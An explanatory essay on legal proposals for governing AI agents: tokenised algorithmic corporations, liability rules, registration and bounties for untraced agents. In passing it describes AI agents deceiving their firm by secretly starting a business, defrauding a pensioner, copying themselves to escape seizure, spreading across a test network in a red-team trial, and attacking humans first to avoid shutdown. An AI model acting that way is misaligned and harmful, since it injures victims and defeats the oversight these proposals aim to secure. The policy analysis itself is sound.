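### How an algorithmic corporation acts

The A-corp avoids the question of how many AI agents there are. It would work roughly like this:

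1. A human owner registers the company. The register records the owner, an identifying number and the company's public key.
2. The owner gives the matching private key to an AI agent that acts as manager.
3. The manager issues limited credentials, called tokens, to other AI agents. One token might allow its holder only to read network settings, and another might allow purchases of up to $100.
4. When an AI agent deals with an outsider, it presents its token. The outsider's software checks the signature and the limits against the register.

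A $150 order would fail if it used a token with a $100 limit. After a dispute, investigators could follow the signatures from the token to the manager's key and then to the owner. The seller would not normally learn the owner's name, just as a shop that takes a card need not know everything the bank knows about the customer.

The technology is ordinary, since web browsers already use digital certificates to check the identity of websites. Wyoming and Tennessee provide some legal precedent by letting DAOs, the model for Argentina's decentralised company, register as legal entities. Arbel and colleagues would not copy the blockchains that DAOs often use, because they tend to favour anonymity.

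An ordinary company can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside her job, but an A-corp could not. Its AI agents have no legal identity of their own, so the law would attribute any validly signed act to the company alone. If an AI agent with a $10,000 token spends $9,000 on useless data, the company must pay the seller and has no claim against the agent. The owner's main protection is a manager that issues smaller tokens.

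The rule is less suited to accidents. Under the proposal, an act legally counts as an A-corp's only if somebody used its certificate. A seller can refuse an unsigned order, but a greenhouse owner can't check for a certificate before a drone crashes through the roof. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to act through registered A-corps whenever they do anything significant in public. Even then, a court would need a rule making the company liable for harm its AI agents cause without signing anything.

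### Whether property would make AI agents careful

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop without regulators having to look inside the company. AI agents need money and computing power whatever their goals, so if a court takes the company's money after a wrong, the agents running it can do less to pursue those goals. A manager therefore has reason to give broad powers only to AI agents that share its goals. Companies whose managers choose badly will waste money until they fail, and the surviving companies should behave like single units with consistent aims.

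This prediction is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. The prediction rests mainly on a comparison with human firms, many of which survive for years despite bitter internal quarrels. The paper also points to an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. The simulation shows that models can take a penalty into account when someone describes it to them, which is easier than running a company for years.

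An A-corp can have consistent aims and still break the law. If a type of fraud earns $500,000 and the expected penalty is $50,000, an efficient A-corp has a good reason to commit it. The prospect that a court could take its money next year may also do little to deter an AI agent that is about to finish its task.

### A $1 million loss and a company with $100,000

Arbel and colleagues would give the owners limited liability, so that they ordinarily risk only what they put into the company. They argue that making an owner pay more for harm she could not have prevented would not prevent future harm and might be unfair. An owner who could have prevented the harm may still be liable under other rules. She remains liable for her own carelessness, and a court can "pierce the veil", or disregard the company, if she mixed its money with hers or gave it too little capital. They also want limited liability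 to give people a reason to register instead of running AI agents anonymously. They would accept unlimited liability if experience showed that owners needed more pressure.

Suppose an A-corp with $100,000 operates warehouse robots, and a fault starts a fire that destroys $1 million of a neighbour's goods. The neighbour never agreed to deal with the company. Under limited liability he recovers $100,000. If the law also makes a sponsor liable without limit, and she has $300,000 apart from her shares, he recovers $400,000. With compulsory insurance of $1 million, he recovers everything, provided the policy covers the fire.

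The rules also affect how much care people take. Suppose a monitoring system would reduce the yearly chance of such a fire from 2 to 1 per cent. It would prevent an average of $10,000 of damage a year, but the people deciding whether to buy it would save only the share of that damage they would have had to pay.

| Rule | Neighbour recovers | Neighbour loses | Yearly saving to those who buy the monitor |
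| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited liability | $100,000 | $900,000 | $1,000 |
| Sponsor with unlimited liability | $400,000 | $600,000 | $4,000 |
| Compulsory insurance | $1,000,000 | nothing | up to $10,000 in lower premiums |

If the monitor costs $3,000 a year, the sponsor has reason to buy it but the owner with limited liability does not. If it costs $6,000, the company has reason to buy it only if an insurer reduces its premium for doing so. An insurer that charged every company the same would leave this one with no financial reason to prevent fires. Insurers could deal with this by inspecting the monitor or making the company pay the first part of any loss.

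Limited liability can also encourage gambling. Suppose a trade has an even chance of earning the company $200,000 or causing $1 million of losses to other people. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the trade loses $400,000 on average. But the company can lose only the $100,000 it has, so the trade is worth $50,000 on average to the company. A manager acting purely in the company's financial interest would accept it. The threat of losing property therefore works best on a company that has enough property to cover the harm it might cause.

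Arbel and colleagues rely partly on veil piercing to deal with companies that have too little money. One case they cite, *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), shows how uncertain that remedy is. A New York taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance of $10,000 a cab. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian, and said that raising the minimum was up to the legislature. A statute creating A-corps could set a suitable minimum from the start.

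### When the owner dies or hides

Leibo and colleagues argue that naming an owner or guardian for every AI agent will not be enough. An owner may say that he neither controlled nor foresaw what his AI agent did. In a contract dispute, treating the software as his tool would often defeat this defense, but only if somebody can find him. An AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own server could keep running for years after its owner dies. Other owners will hide behind shell companies or networks that nobody clearly controls.

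Ownerless agents need not be fraudulent. Leibo and colleagues describe an agent that businesses trust to settle their disputes. The businesses might keep using it after its owner died, even though circumstances had changed and its decisions no longer made sense. By then, switching it off could itself cause a lot of disruption.

Dead owners are probably an easier problem than owners who hide. A dead owner's shares in an A-corp would pass, like other property, to heirs or, if there are none, usually to the state. The heirs may not know that the AI agent exists, but a register would help them find out. A register would not reveal an owner who is deliberately hiding, because he will not have put his name on it.

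Leibo and colleagues take one model from Roman law for cases in which an agent's owner is known. Roman masters could give an enslaved person a fund, the *peculium*, to trade with. An unpaid merchant could sue the master, but usually only up to the value of the fund. If the fund held 1,000 coins and the grain cost 1,500, the merchant received 1,000. If the enslaved person also owed the master 400, the master could deduct that first, leaving the merchant 600. A master who had ordered the purchase himself was liable for the full price.

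The modern version would be registered capital or insurance, held much like money in escrow. That would improve on ordinary limited liability because the owner could not empty the account just before a claim. It would not raise the cap, though, so the neighbour with $1 million of burnt goods would still recover only $100,000 if that was all the fund held. The *peculium* also dealt mainly with business debts. When an enslaved person injured someone, Roman law generally let the master either pay damages or hand over the enslaved person, but a copy of a program would be worth very little to a victim.

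Leibo and colleagues return to the arrest of ships as a way to deal with absent owners. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's working capital or "arrest" its software, but the agent might already have copied itself and acquired new credentials. They compare this with a phoenix company, a new firm set up to escape the old one's debts.

Their answer is to make registration itself valuable. Anyone registering an AI agent might have to deposit money that the agent would forfeit for misconduct. A court could also cancel the registration, and model providers and other AI agents would then refuse to deal with the agent. New copies of it could inherit its record or start on probation. These measures might well stop further harm, but victims would depend on the deposit for compensation, since hardly anyone would buy the registration of an agent known for misconduct.

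### An AI agent that never registers

Suppose somebody releases an AI agent that rents computing power with cryptocurrency, and it cheats a pensioner out of $50,000. Nobody has registered it, so there is no deposit to collect and no registration to cancel.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, uses property law to decide who is responsible for an AI agent. If investigators can trace the agent to its creator, Fagan would make the creator its owner, under the same principle that gives a newborn calf to the owner of the cow. This rule would also cover agents that other AI agents create. In his example, a firm tells its agent to make a profit, and the agent secretly sets up a second business using the firm's inventions. Fagan suggests that a court could hold the firm strictly liable, even if it had not been careless and could not have foreseen what happened.

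Strict liability does not depend on registration, but it would help the pensioner only if she could find the creator and the creator had money. It would also give creators another reason to hide, because they would have to pay even when they had taken every precaution.

Fagan deals separately with AI agents that nobody can trace. If one runs on a firm's private server, the firm would normally become its owner. If it runs on a cloud service with many customers, the first person to break its encryption and take control could keep it, much as a hunter keeps a wild animal. When taking control costs more than the agent is worth, the government could offer a bounty. Fagan wants these agents to have new owners partly because an agent that nobody owns could undercut competitors by paying no tax.

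Suppose it costs $80,000 to break into the AI agent that cheated the pensioner, and its wallet holds $30,000. A hunter who gets to keep the wallet would still need a bounty of more than $50,000 to make a profit. If the hunter has to take over the agent's debts, nobody will want an agent that owes $1 million. If the hunter takes the wallet free of debts, they may end up with the pensioner's money. It would be better to pay victims from the wallet first and give the hunter a fixed fee.

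Bounties might also lead some people to release AI agents to "capture" them and collect the reward. Fagan acknowledges that legislators would have to change the laws against hacking. Hunters might be unable to get a key sealed inside hardware, like TEE_HEE's.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) instead propose making registration a condition of doing business. An AI agent's record would link the agent to a legal person responsible for it and to documents setting out what it may do. Attached software would check each significant act against those documents, then allow it, block it or refer it to a human. If the act falls under rules held on another system, the software would forward it there. Unlike the promoter in the Argentine bill, the responsible person would remain responsible after registration.

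This is a good solution to the problem of an owner dying. The documents can limit the AI agent's authority to a set period, and other people's software would refuse an expired or cancelled credential. If nobody took over, the AI agent would lose its ability to trade in the regulated economy instead of carrying on for years. Blycha and colleagues also describe a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach in which the highest level of registration requires a bond, which would give victims some money to claim.

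The AI agent that cheated the pensioner would find it harder to use banks, shops and computing services that required registration. It could still deal with people who did not check, or steal what it needed. Blycha and colleagues accept that their system would not stop an AI agent from breaking into devices, and that its benefits depend on how many AI agents are registered. They cite an October 2026 report by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a test network in four of five trials. The testers had made the break-ins trivially easy, so the result is better evidence of the model's ability to copy itself than of its skill at hacking.

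Some businesses will also prefer not to check. Arbel and colleagues point out that a money launderer wants anonymity, and that an otherwise honest seller may not want to lose a customer. They suggest joint liability for firms that fail to verify the AI agents they deal with. This seems more useful to the pensioner than the other proposals, because a computing company is easier to find than an anonymous programmer and more likely to have money.

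Suppose the computing company earns $50 from each unregistered customer, and one such customer in 10,000 causes a $1 million loss. Joint liability would cost the company an average of $100 per customer, so it would do better to turn them away. The rule would not apply to a company in a country that had not adopted it.

Some victims would still have nobody to sue. In Britain, motor insurers fund a body that compensates people injured by hit-and-run drivers who can't be traced. A levy on registered AI agents could fund a similar scheme. At $10 a year each, a million agents would raise $10 million, enough to cover 200 losses like the pensioner's before running costs. Honest users would be paying for other people's wrongs, as insured motorists already do.

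### Would property rights reduce conflict with AI?

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the A-corp's designers, had already gone further in a 2024 article. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argued that some future AI systems should have private-law rights of their own, including the right to own property and make contracts. As Leibo and colleagues summarise the argument, an AI without property has nothing to lose, so the threat of a penalty cannot deter it.

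The argument uses a prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The two sides are humans and an AI that has different goals and is powerful enough to threaten them. Humans might switch the AI off or take everything it controls, so it may do better by acting first. Humans can work this out, which gives them a reason to act before the AI does. The scores in the table are made up, and higher numbers mean better results.

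| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans keep the peace | Humans 3, AI 3 | Humans 0, AI 4 |
| Humans attack | Humans 4, AI 0 | Humans 1, AI 1 |

If the AI holds back, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

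Suppose enforceable contracts let the two sides trade, and trade adds 2 to each side's score as long as there is peace. If both keep the peace, each now scores 5, while attacking a peaceful opponent scores only 4, so neither has a reason to attack first. The argument requires only that the AI act as though it would rather keep what it has, whether or not it is conscious or has interests that matter morally.

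Even then, a side that expects an attack still gets a payoff of 1 by fighting and 0 by holding back, so fear alone could start a conflict. Humans would also have to keep their promises, because an AI would have little reason to trust a contract if a court cancelled it whenever the human party complained.

The result also depends on how strong the AI is. If it became so powerful that a successful attack was worth 6 to it, trade worth 5 would no longer be enough to deter it. Property might help it become that powerful, because money buys computing power. Arbel and colleagues reply that a court can see and confiscate what a registered company owns, whereas a hostile AI without a company would collect resources in secret. They add that other A-corps that benefit from trade would have reason to help stop one that turned on humans. This is reassuring only while the courts and the other companies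 are stronger than the hostile AI.

The A-corp gives an AI much less to lose than the 2024 proposal would, because humans own the company. The owner could take all its money as a dividend and close it. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a sensible owner might let the AI use some of the money for its own purposes, as a kind of salary. Unless the law protected that arrangement, the AI would depend on the owner's goodwill.

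### The case against making AI a legal person

The most practical objection is that firms could use personhood to shed liability. Suppose a bank worth $50 million runs a trading program that wrongfully causes a $1 million loss. The bank can pay in full if it is liable, but if the program were a legal person with $100,000 of its own, the bank might tell the victims to sue the program instead. Baeyaert's warning about developers shifting blame onto AI applies here. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", and the next year more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea.

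Supporters can answer that the bank could already put the program into a subsidiary with $100,000. This is a fair reply for the A-corp, because it resembles an ordinary company with stricter rules on disclosing its owners. An AI person with no owner would be worse for victims because, like Bayern's memberless company, it would have nobody behind it for a court to reach.

Personhood would not expose hidden AI agents either. Fagan points out that an AI with legal status could create untraceable AI agents of its own and secretly collect what they earned. Claimants and tax authorities would then have the same difficulty with the AI as they have today with a human who hides.

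LoPucki thought Bayern's company would attract criminals, and he would ban businesses run by algorithms. He worries, among other things, that such businesses would move to whichever country had the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues reply that large countries control access to things these companies need, including customers and computing power. Restricting that access should work against a company that wants to sell openly to Americans. It would be less effective against one that makes its money from fraud, although a ban would have the same weakness.

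A longer-term worry is that successful A-corps could come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could tax them and share out the proceeds, and that humans would still have the vote. But companies already influence legislation without voting, and much richer ones would presumably have more influence over their own taxes.
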